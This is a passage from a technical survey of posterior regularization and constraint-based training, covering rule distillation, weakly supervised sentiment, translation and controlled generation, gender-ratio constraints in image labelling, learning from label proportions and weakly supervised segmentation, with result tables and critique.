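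None of the classifiers succeeded on more than 25% of the SST2 sentences, but a failure doesn't always mean that the classifier relied on the wrong clause. A misclassified sentence also counts as a failure, and with only a few words in each clause, a real difference can easily miss statistical significance. The comparison between distilled and ordinary classifiers is more informative, because the same criteria apply to both. A convolutional network with word vectors from BERT, a later pretrained language model, had an accuracy of 82.6% without distillation and 82.4% with it. Its success rate, measured with the explanation method LIME, was 20.4% without distillation and 20.6% with it.

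These figures are for versions that left BERT's weights unchanged. The fine-tuned versions are about 98% accurate, which is suspiciously high for sentences that Gupta and colleagues chose for their difficulty.

On the tweets, the explanation methods sometimes gave conflicting results. For a recurrent network with BERT vectors, distillation raised the success rate from 8% to 19% when measured with one method, but lowered it from 10% to 9% when measured with LIME. Gupta and his co-authors conclude that distillation brings almost no improvement on any measure. For SST2, this agrees with the re-test, but the tweet results are too inconsistent to confirm or refute it.

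### Why the rule stayed outside the weights

A likely explanation is that the rule added little to what the student learned from the labels. Suppose that during training the student already predicts 0.99 for a sentence labelled positive, and clause B is again 0.9 positive. The teacher's prediction is then 0.999, and imitating it hardly changes the weights. The teacher differs substantially from the student only on sentences that the student has not yet fitted, and on those the label usually supplies the same correction. On a new sentence without a label, the student may predict 0.4, and the projection can change that prediction substantially.

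If this explanation is right, training with a rule should help more when labels are missing or unreliable. Word alignment fits this pattern, since the model was trained without labels and the one-to-one constraint did carry over to its own predictions. The re-test covered one rule on one fully labelled dataset, so it does not contradict that result. It also did not repeat the experiment with 5% of the labels.

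Chen and colleagues tested a case in between, in which paid online workers had labelled every training sentence but many of the labels were wrong. The program estimates each worker's error rates and combines them with the network's prediction to get a probability for each possible true label. It then adjusts these probabilities to fit the rules more closely, and trains the network on a mixture of the original and adjusted probabilities. A rule can therefore correct a mistaken label before the network learns from it. The program also uses the mixture to update its estimate of each worker's error rates.

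For comparison, AggNet uses the same model of the workers without any rules. "Correct labels" is an ordinary network trained on the true labels:

| Task | AggNet | Student | Teacher | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy, 50 runs) | 78.47 | 78.85 | 79.22 | 79.26 |
| Named entities (F1, 30 runs) | 60.09 | 62.69 | 64.06 | 72.98 |

Here the students did improve. The gain on sentiment was small but statistically significant, and it closed about half of the gap to a network trained on correct labels. The gain on named entities was larger, and the rules also improved the estimated training labels more, raising their F1 score from 75.0 to 79.1. For sentiment, the "but" rule raised label accuracy only from 91.6% to 91.8%. It had few errors to correct because the workers had labelled the data fairly well, with more than five labels for each sentence.

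In the named-entity task, Chen and colleagues also made their own addition of giving more weight to sentences that more workers had labelled, which presumably accounts for some of the gain. The teacher was again better than the student in both tasks.

### Learning sentiment without document labels

With no labels at all, a constraint also has to help determine what the classes mean. Zeng and Song (2021), in *Variational Weakly Supervised Sentiment Analysis with Posterior Regularization*, trained a classifier on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon, treating the sentiment of each review as a hidden variable. A program first extracts opinion words, such as "delicious" in "they have delicious food". A convolutional network then reads the review and predicts its sentiment c, and a second model predicts the opinion words w from that sentiment. Training maximizes, for each opinion word,

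Σ_c q(c | x) log( p(w | c) p(c) ) + H(q)

where q(c | x) is the network's prediction and H(q) is its entropy, which rewards uncertainty. Apart from some approximations, this is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the word. As with the tagger's hidden states, likelihood alone does not tie the variable to its intended meaning. If half the reviews mention a big room and half a small one, it might end up standing for room size.

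To prevent this, Zeng and Song chose three keywords for each class, such as "great" and "awful", and first trained the network on reviews that contained them. They then added a penalty for pairs of reviews. The penalty grows with the distance between the two predicted sentiments if the reviews' opinion words have similar meanings, and shrinks with that distance if the words have opposite meanings.

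Despite its name, the method does not project anything. The penalty applies directly to the network's own predictions, as in generalized expectation, and uses ordinary Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence. The network can therefore predict without it after training. F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of opinion words | 59.8 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
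| Keywords only | 74.4 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| Hidden sentiment variable | 80.1 | 78.3 | 75.3 |
| Hidden variable and pair penalty | 84.3 | 80.3 | 76.4 |

The penalty also cut the standard deviation of the results on Yelp from 1.8 points to 0.1. Most of the improvement over keywords on Yelp and Amazon came from the hidden-variable model, but the penalty helped on all three datasets.

Zeng and Song still used between 2,000 and 3,800 labelled reviews from each site to choose the strength of the penalty and the thresholds for similar and opposite words. On Yelp, a strong penalty made the results much worse. They also assumed equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which was true of their data. They trained the network without labels and tested it on the same reviews, so the scores don't show how well it would handle new ones.

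Mixed reviews caused problems here too. The penalty treated two reviews as the same class if each contained both positive and negative words, on the assumption that most such reviews are complaints that begin with a compliment. As a result, the network misjudged a favourable IMDB review that called an actor good but annoying.

### Rules and pretrained language models

Projection can still help a pretrained model when the test examples differ from the training data. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) trained BERT to extract the answer to a question from a passage. Their partly learned constraints favour answers from sentences whose names, dates and descriptive words match those in the question. For a question about Canada, the model should become less likely to take its answer from a sentence about America.

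In one test, BERT trained only on examples with altered meanings, such as a changed country or date, and then answered questions in which synonyms replaced some of the words. Its F1 score was 26.4 without the constraints and 66.1 with them. The test suits the method because the constraints look up synonyms in external dictionaries. It is also weak evidence about distillation, because the final predictions came from the projection. In training, the loss for imitating the projection had a weight of 0.005, compared with 1 for matching the correct answers.

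More recent work on language models keeps the student and teacher but replaces the projection with an instruction. The teacher has the rule or other guidance in its prompt, and the student learns to make the same predictions without it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student first writes a response without the guidance, and training then reduces KL(student ‖ teacher) on that response. The cross-entropy in the 2016 method instead reduces KL(teacher ‖ student). Nobody has to express the rule as a truth value when it is in the prompt, but without a constraint set or multiplier, the teacher follows the rule only as well as the model follows instructions.

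*Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) applies this to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A rule that helps with one difficulty may be irrelevant a few steps later, so the method measures how much the rule changes the model's predictions. It gives the teacher's predictions less weight where the change is small, and stops the teaching once the rule's influence stays low. The evaluation removes the rule, so any benefit has to come from the student's weights. *When Context Returns* (2026) tests students without the guidance and with it restored, on question answering, text games and mathematics, to check whether a model that has learned to work without an instruction can still use it.

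## Translation and text generation, where outputs cannot be listed

A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so a program can project its prediction with a few multiplications. A translation network with a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible outputs of 20 words. The forward-backward algorithm can handle similarly huge numbers of taggings, but only because a hidden Markov model is a product of small factors. A translation network instead computes

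p_θ(y | x) = Π_j p_θ(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

Each word's probability depends on all the earlier words. Two beginnings that differ in one word can lead to different probabilities for everything that follows, so a program has to treat them separately.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of T words ends in "love". With a vocabulary of |V| words, an exact answer requires a sum over roughly |V|^T texts. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* points out that finding the probability of a single word at a single position is in general #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

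The formula for the projected distribution q still holds. Given λ and two finished translations, a program can compute their relative probability under q. But it can't compute Z(λ) or the average of φ, so it can't search for λ exactly. It also can't generate a translation from q, because choosing the first word would require knowing how likely each option is to lead to a sentence that meets the requirement. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried replacing the exact projection with a sample of candidates, a second translation system, or another neural network.

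### A log-linear target and sampled candidates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization*, wanted a Chinese-English network to use a bilingual dictionary and to stop omitting or repeating parts of the source. They gave each dictionary entry a feature that is 1 if the Chinese word is in the source and its English equivalent is in the translation. Phrases had similar features. A length feature was highest when the translation had 1.236 times as many words as the source. The last feature measured coverage:

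φ(x, y) = Σ_i log min( Σ_j a_ij, 1 )

Here a_ij is the attention weight on source word i when the network produces translated word j. The sum is close to zero if every source word received enough attention, and strongly negative if some received almost none.

A bound on such a feature is hard to choose. If each source word receives a total attention of 0.8, coverage is −2.2 for a ten-word sentence and −8.9 for a 40-word one. A minimum of −3 would not affect the short sentence, but would require an attention of about 0.93 per word in the long one. Zhang and colleagues also found that a loose bound often made training unstable and kept it from converging.

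They therefore replaced the constraint set with a single target distribution:

Q(y | x) = exp( γ · φ(x, y) ) / Σ_{y′} exp( γ · φ(x, y′) )

This is a log-linear model, and γ holds one weight per feature. The formula resembles the projection formula but lacks the factor p_θ(y | x), so Q is not the allowed distribution closest to the network's own. Over all possible strings, Q could give a jumble of dictionary words as much probability as a fluent sentence.

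To avoid this, the training procedure samples 80 candidate translations of each source sentence from the network and rescales Q so that it adds up to 1 over them. It raises the network's probabilities for the same candidates to the power 0.2, which makes them more even, and then rescales them in the same way. The divergence between the two resulting distributions replaces the full KL term.

Suppose there are three candidates, and the network makes the first eight times as probable as each of the others. After flattening, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.28 and 0.28. If only the second candidate contains a dictionary translation, with a weight of 1, Q assigns the three 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The divergence is 0.19 nats, and gradient descent reduces it by making the second candidate more probable. Training also raises the likelihood of the human translation.

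If none of the network's candidates contains the dictionary translation of a word, that feature is 0 for all of them and cancels out of Q, so the method can't teach the network that translation. The network therefore has to be fairly good before training with the features begins. Zhang and colleagues started from one they had trained for four days, and training with the features took another three.

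The researchers wanted to fix the weights γ in advance but found them hard to set by hand, so they learned them along with the network by minimizing the same divergence. Training can therefore move Q towards the network as well as the network towards Q. The designer chooses the properties, but training sets their weights, and there is no bound on how far the translations must satisfy them.

The training data were 1.25 million sentence pairs. BLEU scores over the combined test sets were:

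| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.11 |
| Coverage feature used only when translating | 29.72 |
| Constraint set, best combination of features | 30.60 |
| Log-linear target, dictionary only | 32.27 |
| Log-linear target, all features | 32.51 |
| Log-linear target, all features, no reranking | 31.96 |

In reranking, the network generates several translations and the program picks the one with the highest log p_θ(y | x) + γ · φ(x, y). Reranking accounted for about half a point of the 3.4-point gain, so most of the improvement was in the network itself. The dictionary alone gave 3.2 points. It came from a statistical translation system, presumably trained on the same sentence pairs. If so, the dictionary only made information already in the training data easier to learn.

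Some of the gain may not come from the features. Each type of feature alone raised BLEU by at least 1.6 points, although the types measure quite different things. Extra training on sampled candidates might have helped whatever the target was, and a run with a uniform Q would have tested this. The comparison with the constraint set may also be unfair, because the researchers stopped each projection after ten steps. Stopping early made word alignments much worse in the 2010 study by Graça and colleagues.

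### A statistical translator as the constraint

Unsupervised translation starts with text in two languages but no sentences paired with their translations. The usual method is back-translation. To train a French-to-English model, a program translates real English sentences into French with the current English-to-French model and uses the resulting pairs as training data. The French sentences contain the English-to-French model's mistakes, and each model learns from the other's errors.

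Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with SMT as Posterior Regularization*, give the example of the French word "malade". Some generated pairs correctly matched it with "ill" or "sick", but a few matched it with "ill-fated", and the neural model began to use that translation in new sentences. A phrase-based statistical system, which stores phrase pairs in a table with their probabilities, is less affected by such occasional errors because it estimates the probabilities from counts and discards rare pairs.

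Ren and colleagues used such a system as q. The constraint set then contains the distributions that a phrase-based system can represent, and no one has to write a feature or choose a bound. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Learn word vectors for each language separately, align the two sets of vectors, and build a rough word-translation table from their similarities. Combine it with a language model to get the first statistical system.
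2. Train neural models in both directions on that system's translations, then on a mixture of these and back-translations.
3. Build a new statistical system from the neural models' translations.
4. Train the neural models on the new system's output, first alone and then mixed with back-translations, and return to step 3.

Step 3 only approximates the projection it replaces. The projection would minimize KL(q ‖ p_θ), but fitting a system to the neural model's translations comes closer to minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ q). The program also keeps only one translation per sentence, so the proof that the objective never falls does not apply.

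With 50 million sentences per language, BLEU scores on the 2014 news test sets changed as follows:

| Step | French to English | English to French | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statistical system | 15.34 | 11.74 | 11.03 | 8.14 |
| First neural models | 24.06 | 24.82 | 16.29 | 12.88 |
| Second statistical system | 26.49 | 27.64 | 17.34 | 14.81 |
| Second neural models | 28.29 | 29.02 | 19.61 | 16.02 |
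| Third statistical system | 28.64 | 29.21 | 19.87 | 16.29 |
| Third neural models | 28.79 | 29.17 | 20.04 | 16.43 |

One test sentence was about a visit to guarantee that no dollar of a rescue plan would be spent on extra bureaucracy. The first neural model dropped the negation and wrote "any dollar from the rescue plan will be spent". The next statistical system restored "no dollar" but produced a clumsy sentence, and the next neural model kept the correction and made the sentence fluent.

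The starting point mattered more than the later filtering. When Ren and colleagues started the neural models from word-by-word translations instead of the first statistical system's output, the French-to-English score fell from 24.06 to 12.29. The later rounds together added 4.7 points. They attribute the improvement from one neural model to the next entirely to the statistical system, but each round also included more back-translation, and they did not run the same number of rounds without the statistical system.

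Earlier systems provide some indirect evidence. A neural system by Lample and colleagues, trained with back-translation and no statistical component, scored 24.18 from French to English, about the same as the first neural model here. Their statistical system scored 27.16, and adding its output to the last round of neural training gave 27.68. Repeated exchange therefore gained about one point over a single combination at the end. When Lample and colleagues instead added the neural system's output to the last round of statistical training, the score fell to 26.29. Ren and colleagues suggest that by then the neural errors were too frequent for counting to separate them from good translations, which would mean that the filter works only while errors are still rare.

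### An inference network in place of the projection

Li and Rush (2020), in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, generated text from tables. A table might list a name ("Clowns"), a type ("coffee shop") and a nearby place ("Clare Hall"). The desired output is a sentence such as "Clowns is a coffee shop near Clare Hall". To control which facts the sentence mentions and in what order, they added a hidden control state for each word. Ideally, "coffee" and "shop" would both have the state for the type field.

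The generator alternates between generating a state and generating a word, each conditioned on all previous states and words. The state sequence z is unobserved during training, when only the sentence y is given. Computing the posterior over z is as intractable as summing over sentences, because the generator lacks the independence that the forward-backward algorithm requires.

Li and Rush therefore trained a second model, the inference network, to supply q(z | x, y). It reads the whole sentence, divides it into segments of up to eight words, and scores each possible state for each segment. Its total score, unlike the generator's, is a sum over segments and neighbouring pairs of states, so a version of forward-backward can compute probabilities and draw samples.

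To train both models, they needed an objective that avoids the intractable posterior. By definition,

KL(q ‖ p_θ(z | x, y)) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p_θ(z | x, y)]

The posterior equals p_θ(y, z | x) / p_θ(y | x). Substituting this and rearranging gives

log p_θ(y | x) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(z | x, y)) = E_q[log p_θ(y, z | x)] + H(q)

where H(q) = −E_q[log q(z)] is the entropy of q. The right-hand side needs only the joint probability of the sentence and a sampled state sequence, which the generator computes as a product of its choices.

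Now let R(q) measure how far q violates the designer's requirements, and let σ be the price of a violation. The regularized objective is

log p_θ(y | x) − min_q [ KL(q ‖ p_θ(z | x, y)) + σR(q) ]

Any particular q costs at least as much as the minimum, so

objective ≥ E_q[log p_θ(y, z | x)] + H(q) − σR(q)

Training maximizes this lower bound. Improving the inference network tightens the bound and serves as the projection step, while improving the generator serves as the fitting step. One network learns to produce q for all sentences, which avoids a new search for each one. If that network can't represent the best q for some sentence, the bound stays below the true objective.

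Without R, the states could mean anything, like the hidden states of an unsupervised tagger. Li and Rush used three penalties to link the states to the table's fields. When a phrase exactly matches a table entry, the first penalty is one minus the probability that the phrase has that field's state. If q gives "coffee shop" the type state with probability 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. The second applies when a phrase has a field's state but doesn't match the field. The third applies when the average number of segments assigned to a field differs from one. All three depend only on averages under q.

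They tested the method on E2E, about 50,000 restaurant descriptions with eight fields, using recurrent networks. BLEU scores were:

| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No control states | 70.81 | 66.34 |
| States without penalties | 69.10 | – |
| States fixed in advance by exact matches | 69.36 | – |
| States with penalties | 72.93 | 67.12 |

Adding hidden states without penalties lowered the score by 1.7 points, and adding the penalties then raised it by 3.8. The model with both beat the model without states by 2.1 points on the validation set but by 0.8 on the test set, where the best specialized system scored 68.60. Fixing the states in advance worked less well, partly because two fields sometimes have the same value, and the automatic labels then often refer to the wrong field.

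The penalties hardly changed how well the generator predicted E2E sentences. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, was 3.74 without them and 3.70 with them. On WikiBio, a set of about 700,000 biographies with thousands of fields, the penalties raised perplexity from 3.82 to 4.07, and a variant that learned to group the fields into fewer states raised it to 4.58. Giving the states a fixed meaning therefore made prediction worse on the larger dataset. The better of the two constrained models scored 44.7 BLEU on WikiBio, compared with 43.7 for a standard network and 44.9 for one with a special table encoder.

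A user can fix a sequence of states and let the generator fill in the words, for example to mention the location before the name. To test whether the states keep their meaning, Li and Rush checked the words that the generator produced under each field's state. On E2E, all the words came from the matching field of the table, and the states covered every field. When the states were fixed in advance, 99.6% of the words came from the matching field, and the states covered 83.3% of the fields. These results measure the generator's own choices, made before the sentence exists, so here the model did follow q even though q was conditioned on the finished sentence.

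The measure is still a weak test of whether a sentence is true. In one demonstration, the researchers asked for sentences that gave the facts about Clowns, a coffee shop, in eight different orders. Two of the sentences confused the shop with the nearby place, and one described Clare Hall as a coffee shop near Clowns. A check that matches words to fields can miss this kind of error. Both the penalties and the measure also depend on exact wording, so neither matches "cheap" to a price below ten dollars.

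### What pretrained language models changed

Large pretrained models seldom need features that stop them from dropping a clause or repeating a place name. Pretraining on text in many languages has also largely replaced the word tables that Ren and colleagues built as a starting point. Users can get many styles and orderings by writing an instruction, without hidden states or further training. In more recent work, researchers use posterior regularization mainly to define a target distribution around an existing model, and then look for an efficient way to sample from it.

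Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, leave the pretrained model unchanged and apply a strict rule one word at a time. Let R(y_1…y_i) be the probability that a text with this beginning will satisfy the rule if the model finishes it. Then

q(y_i | x, y_1…y_{i−1}) = p(y_i | x, y_1…y_{i−1}) × R(y_1…y_i) / R(y_1…y_{i−1})

Suppose a model starts its output with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. The rule is satisfied by 10% of the outputs that start with "The" and 40% of those that start with "A". The overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22, so q starts with "The" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.22 ≈ 0.27 and with "A" with probability 0.73.

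Computing R exactly is intractable, so a smaller network, NADO, learns to predict it. The program samples texts from the pretrained model, checks each finished text against the rule, and trains NADO to predict the result from every partial version of the text. If NADO's estimates are always within 10% of the true values, the distribution it produces for a 20-word text can be up to 4.0 nats from q. This limit falls to 0.19 nats if the estimates are also consistent from one word to the next, so training penalizes inconsistency.

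In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing a given set of words. NADO raised the share of words included from 87.0% to 97.1%, and BLEU from 23.5 to 30.8. Training the same extra network only to imitate successful samples gave 90.2% and 24.8, so most of the gain came from predicting success. In Spanish-English translation that had to be formal, BLEU rose from 16.98 to about 21. The reference translations were formal rewrites and NADO tended to remove words like "uh" and "gonna", so part of that gain may reflect tidier wording instead of better translation.

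Like the 80-candidate method, NADO learns little if the model's samples almost never satisfy the rule. *DiNADO* (2024) identifies vanishing gradients as a weakness in this case and changes how the network scales its estimates.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) use samples to estimate the multipliers for a requirement on an average. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled texts mention a woman, and the requirement is that half do. Each of the 200 then needs a weight of 4, so that their total weight equals that of the other 800. Their formula has a plus sign in the exponent, so λ is log 4, or 1.39. They then train a copy of the model on weighted samples, and draw new samples from the copy once it is closer to the target than the previous sampler.

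The 2024 paper by Meng and colleagues uses NADO to estimate q during training and updates the estimate as the language model changes. Without control, 23.0% of Llama-7B's continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen dataset were toxic. Steering the unchanged model with NADO reduced this to 14.4%, and training reduced it to 10.9%. When training also included general text to preserve other abilities, the toxic share was 14.2%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 35.1% to 33.9%. The same classifier labelled the training samples and measured toxicity afterwards, so the toxicity scores don't show whether the model also avoids toxic text that the classifier misses.

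Later work still uses sampled KL terms, but with better estimators. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) uses a Rao-Blackwellized estimate of the KL term to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. This estimate samples the beginnings of texts but sums exactly over the next token. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to the inference network, a language model fine-tuned to sample from posteriors that cannot feasibly be computed exactly, such as the distribution over the missing middle of a text.

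*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how close such methods come to q. For a strict rule, generating texts and keeping only those that satisfy it gives exact samples from q, but this is slow when few do. The researchers generated a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and defined 21 tasks in which between one in ten and one in 100,000 responses had a particular property, such as containing a swear word.

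No method was accurate with little compute. On one swearing task, the best system prompt took about 19,000 runs of the model to find, and its responses had a divergence of about 25 nats from q. Fine-tuning on exact samples reduced the divergence to 3.1 or 4.3 nats, depending on the direction in which it was measured, but took 3.7 million runs. Across the tasks, the methods of Khalifa and colleagues and of Hu, Jain and colleagues did not clearly beat this simple fine-tuning with the same compute. These methods mostly failed on the rarest properties, where they found few examples to learn from. If one response in ten already satisfies a rule, discarding the others gives exact samples without training and takes ten attempts per sample on average.

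## Constraints on proportions across a dataset

A designer may know that a third of the images in a set show a man. This requirement concerns the whole set, so no single image can satisfy or break it. Designers often know such proportions, for instance from a census or hospital records, when they can't label individual examples. The penalty on the number of tags per word also covered a whole corpus, but it depended on each tag's highest probability across a word's occurrences. Calculating a proportion only requires adding up probabilities across the examples, which makes the projection much easier.

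### One multiplier for every example

Suppose every image shows either a man or a woman, and at least a third should show a man. Give each image i a feature φ_i of −2/3 if its label is "man" and 1/3 if its label is "woman". The feature of the whole dataset is the sum of these, and its expected value may be at most zero. Because the model predicts each image separately, the projection also splits into one formula per image:

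q(y_i) ∝ p_θ(y_i | x_i) exp( −λ φ_i(y_i) )

The multiplier λ is the same for all images and the two labels differ by 1 in φ_i, so the projection multiplies each image's odds of "man" by e^λ. If the model gives three images probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35 of showing a man, the average is 0.17. Multiplying the odds by 2.98 (λ = 1.09) raises the probabilities to 0.14, 0.25 and 0.62, which average one third, and the largest increase is for the image the model was least sure about.

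For a single sentence, a constraint on an average still allowed taggings without a verb. In a large dataset, the sampled proportion usually falls much closer to its average. If a program draws labels for 1,000 images from q, the standard deviation of the share of men is at most 1.6 percentage points.

A program finds λ by following the slope of the dual, which is the expected total of φ under q. This total is a sum over images, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, and the program never has to hold the whole dataset in memory. Averaging the proportions from each batch would not work. If one batch has one person, who is a man, and another has nine people, none of them men, the proportions average 50%, although only 10% of the people are men.

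### Gender ratios in image labelling

*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) applied this to a model that names the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. The data were labelled photographs from the imSitu collection, limited to activities that people perform and to images whose labels indicate a gender. The labels distinguish only men and women, as annotators perceived them.

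For an activity v, their measure of bias is the share of men in the model's predictions:

B(v) = Σ_i p_θ(v, man | x_i) / Σ_i [ p_θ(v, man | x_i) + p_θ(v, woman | x_i) ]

The target b*(v) is the same share among the training image labels. Amplification is B(v) − b*(v), with the sign reversed for activities where women are the majority, so a positive value always means a larger imbalance. If men are 33% of the people cooking in the training data and 16% in the predictions, the amplification is 0.17.

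The constraint requires B(v) to be within a margin γ of b*(v) on the test set. B(v) is a ratio, but multiplying each bound by the ratio's denominator turns it into a sum over images. For the upper bound, the feature is 1 − b* − γ for a man performing the activity, −b* − γ for a woman performing it, and 0 for any other activity. The lower bound has a similar feature, so each activity has two multipliers, at most one of which is needed at a time.

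These multipliers can also change which activity the model predicts. With the earlier λ of 1.09 and a target of one third, the projection multiplies the probability of "man cooking" by 2.07 and that of "woman cooking" by 0.70. If the model had rated "woman cooking" only slightly more probable than "woman washing" for an image, the prediction could therefore change to "woman washing".

Jia and colleagues estimated the multipliers from batches of 39 images, going through the test images ten times. They counted a violation when the difference exceeded 0.05, but used a margin of 0.001 for the projection itself. The results were:

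| Measure on the test set | Before | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraints | 109 | 5 |
| Mean amplification in the probabilities | 0.032 | −0.005 |
| Mean amplification in top predictions | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy (%) | 23.2 | 23.1 |

An exact projection would have brought every activity within 0.001 of its target. Five activities were still off by more than 0.05, and the mean slightly overshot zero, so the search for the multipliers had not fully converged. A batch of 39 images contains few or no examples of most activities, which makes the estimates noisy.

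Most of the amplification in top predictions remained, because the constraint doesn't apply to them. If q gives every cooking image a one-third probability of showing a man, the proportion is right, but the most probable label is "woman" for every image. Sampling labels from q would reproduce the proportion but make more mistakes on individual images.

The accuracy figure covers activities and all the roles in them, so it doesn't show whether the changed gender labels were more often correct. There is little reason to expect that they were, because for a given activity the projection shifts every image's odds by the same factor, whatever the image shows.

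The projection also doesn't change the model's weights, so each new set of images requires a new search for the multipliers. The targets are only appropriate if the new set has roughly the same proportions as the training data. Because the targets come from labelled training images, the constraint here adds no information beyond the labels. It corrects the model's exaggeration of an imbalance in the training data but keeps the imbalance itself.

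It is unclear why a model trained by maximum likelihood exaggerates at all. Jia and colleagues found that amplification grew as the model began to overfit and its predictions became more extreme, and they suspect overfitting is a main cause.

### Constraining top predictions instead

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which first measured this effect, had put the constraint on the final labels. It required the share of men among the top predictions for each activity to be within 0.05 of the training share. Its algorithm picks the best labelling of each image, counts the men and women, and raises the multipliers of the violated constraints. It then adjusts the scores and predicts again, repeating the process up to 100 times.

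The multipliers are again the same for all images, but the counts change in jumps. A small increase in λ may change no labels or flip several at once, and some constraints may not hold for any value of λ. On the imSitu test images, violations fell from 149 to 102 and mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%. On a second task, labelling 66 kinds of object in photographs from the COCO dataset, violations fell from 38 to 16 and amplification from 0.040 to 0.021.

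Constraining the top predictions removed about 40% of their amplification on imSitu, compared with 31% when Jia and colleagues constrained the probabilities. This comparison is only rough because the initial amplification was very different, at 0.042 and 0.097 respectively. The 2017 constraint is more relevant to a system that acts on its top prediction. The projection is more suitable when later steps use the probabilities, for example as measures of confidence.

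### Learning from proportions alone

Proportions can also replace individual labels in training. In learning from label proportions, the training data consists of groups of examples, called bags, and the share of each class in each bag. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) stresses that the goal is still to predict individual labels correctly. Larger bags make this harder, because 10,000 examples in bags of 100 provide only 100 sets of proportions.

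*Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026) writes the likelihood of the observed proportions as a sum over all labellings of the bag consistent with them. It assumes that, given the bag, each label depends only on its own example. A bag of 100 images with 33 men has about 3 × 10²⁶ consistent labellings, but a program can sum their probabilities quickly by keeping a running count of men. The negative logarithm of this sum is the semantic loss for the rule "exactly 33 of these images show a man". Posterior regularization would instead fix the expected number of men in each bag, with one multiplier per bag.

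If every bag has the same proportions, a classifier can satisfy this average constraint without looking at the images, by giving every image a one-third probability of showing a man. The strict version penalizes this solution, since independent draws from those probabilities would often give the wrong number of men, but labelling any 33 images as men would satisfy it. Bags with different proportions are more informative, because if one is 10% men and another 60%, the classifier has to find something that differs between their images.

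Recent work, such as *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026), uses the same set-up with neural classifiers.

### Segmenting images from tags and sizes

In image segmentation, a network assigns every pixel to a class such as "cat" or "background". An image is a bag of pixels, and a tag or the rough size of an object describes the whole bag. Tags take much less work than outlines, which people have to draw by hand.

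Pathak, Krähenbühl and Darrell (2015), in *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, used a projection and noted its similarity to posterior regularization. In each training image, an untagged class must have no pixels. A tagged class should have at least 5% of the pixels, with slack allowed, and the background should have between 30% and 70%. All the pixels in an image share one multiplier for each constraint. The program solves for the multipliers in under 30 milliseconds, then takes one gradient step towards the projected distribution and moves on to the next image.

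They tested the network on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes. The usual score, mean IoU, divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages over classes. Trained on tags alone, the network scored 35.6% on the test set. Adding one bit per tag, indicating whether the object covered more than a tenth of the image, raised this to 43.3%. At the time, the best network trained on full outlines scored 66.4%.

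Pathak and colleagues considered a direct penalty on the network's output hard and expensive to compute. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained-CNN Losses for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, found that it was neither. Let V be the sum of the pixels' probabilities of belonging to the target, which is the predicted size, and let a and b be its bounds. They added a multiple of this penalty to the loss:

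(V − a)² if V < a, (V − b)² if V > b, and 0 otherwise

The main task was to outline the left ventricle of the heart in MRI scans, with labels for only 0.1% of the pixels. Those labels alone gave a Dice score of 0.150. (Dice is another measure of overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match.) Kervadec and colleagues then compared their penalty with their own version of the 2015 method:

| Information about each image slice | Projection | Direct penalty |
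|---|---|---|
| Whether the ventricle is visible | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| The same size range for every slice | 0.785 | 0.800 |
| The slice's own size, within 10% | 0.790 | 0.871 |

Training on full outlines gave 0.887. The direct penalty came close to this when it had individual sizes, while the projection hardly benefited from them. The penalty was also at least twice as fast. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that, early in training, the projection labels similar-looking patches as both target and background, and that the network then learns these mistakes and does not recover.

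This may not be the whole explanation, because the two methods are closely related. If a pixel has probability p_i of belonging to the target, a small violation moves its score by an amount proportional to p_i(1 − p_i) under either method. Putting the constraint on q instead of the network therefore can't account for the gap by itself. The methods respond differently to large violations. Kervadec and colleagues also tuned the weight of their penalty, whereas the divergence in standard posterior regularization has a weight of 1. How well the search for the multipliers performed could also matter, although they report that limiting it to 500 steps worked as well as the original limit of 3,000.

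In a separate test on vertebrae, the upper bound on size mattered far more than the lower one. Raising the upper bound from 1,100 to 5,000 pixels made the network mark too large a region and reduced the Dice score from 0.79 to 0.67. Lowering the minimum from 80 pixels to zero reduced the score by less than 0.01.

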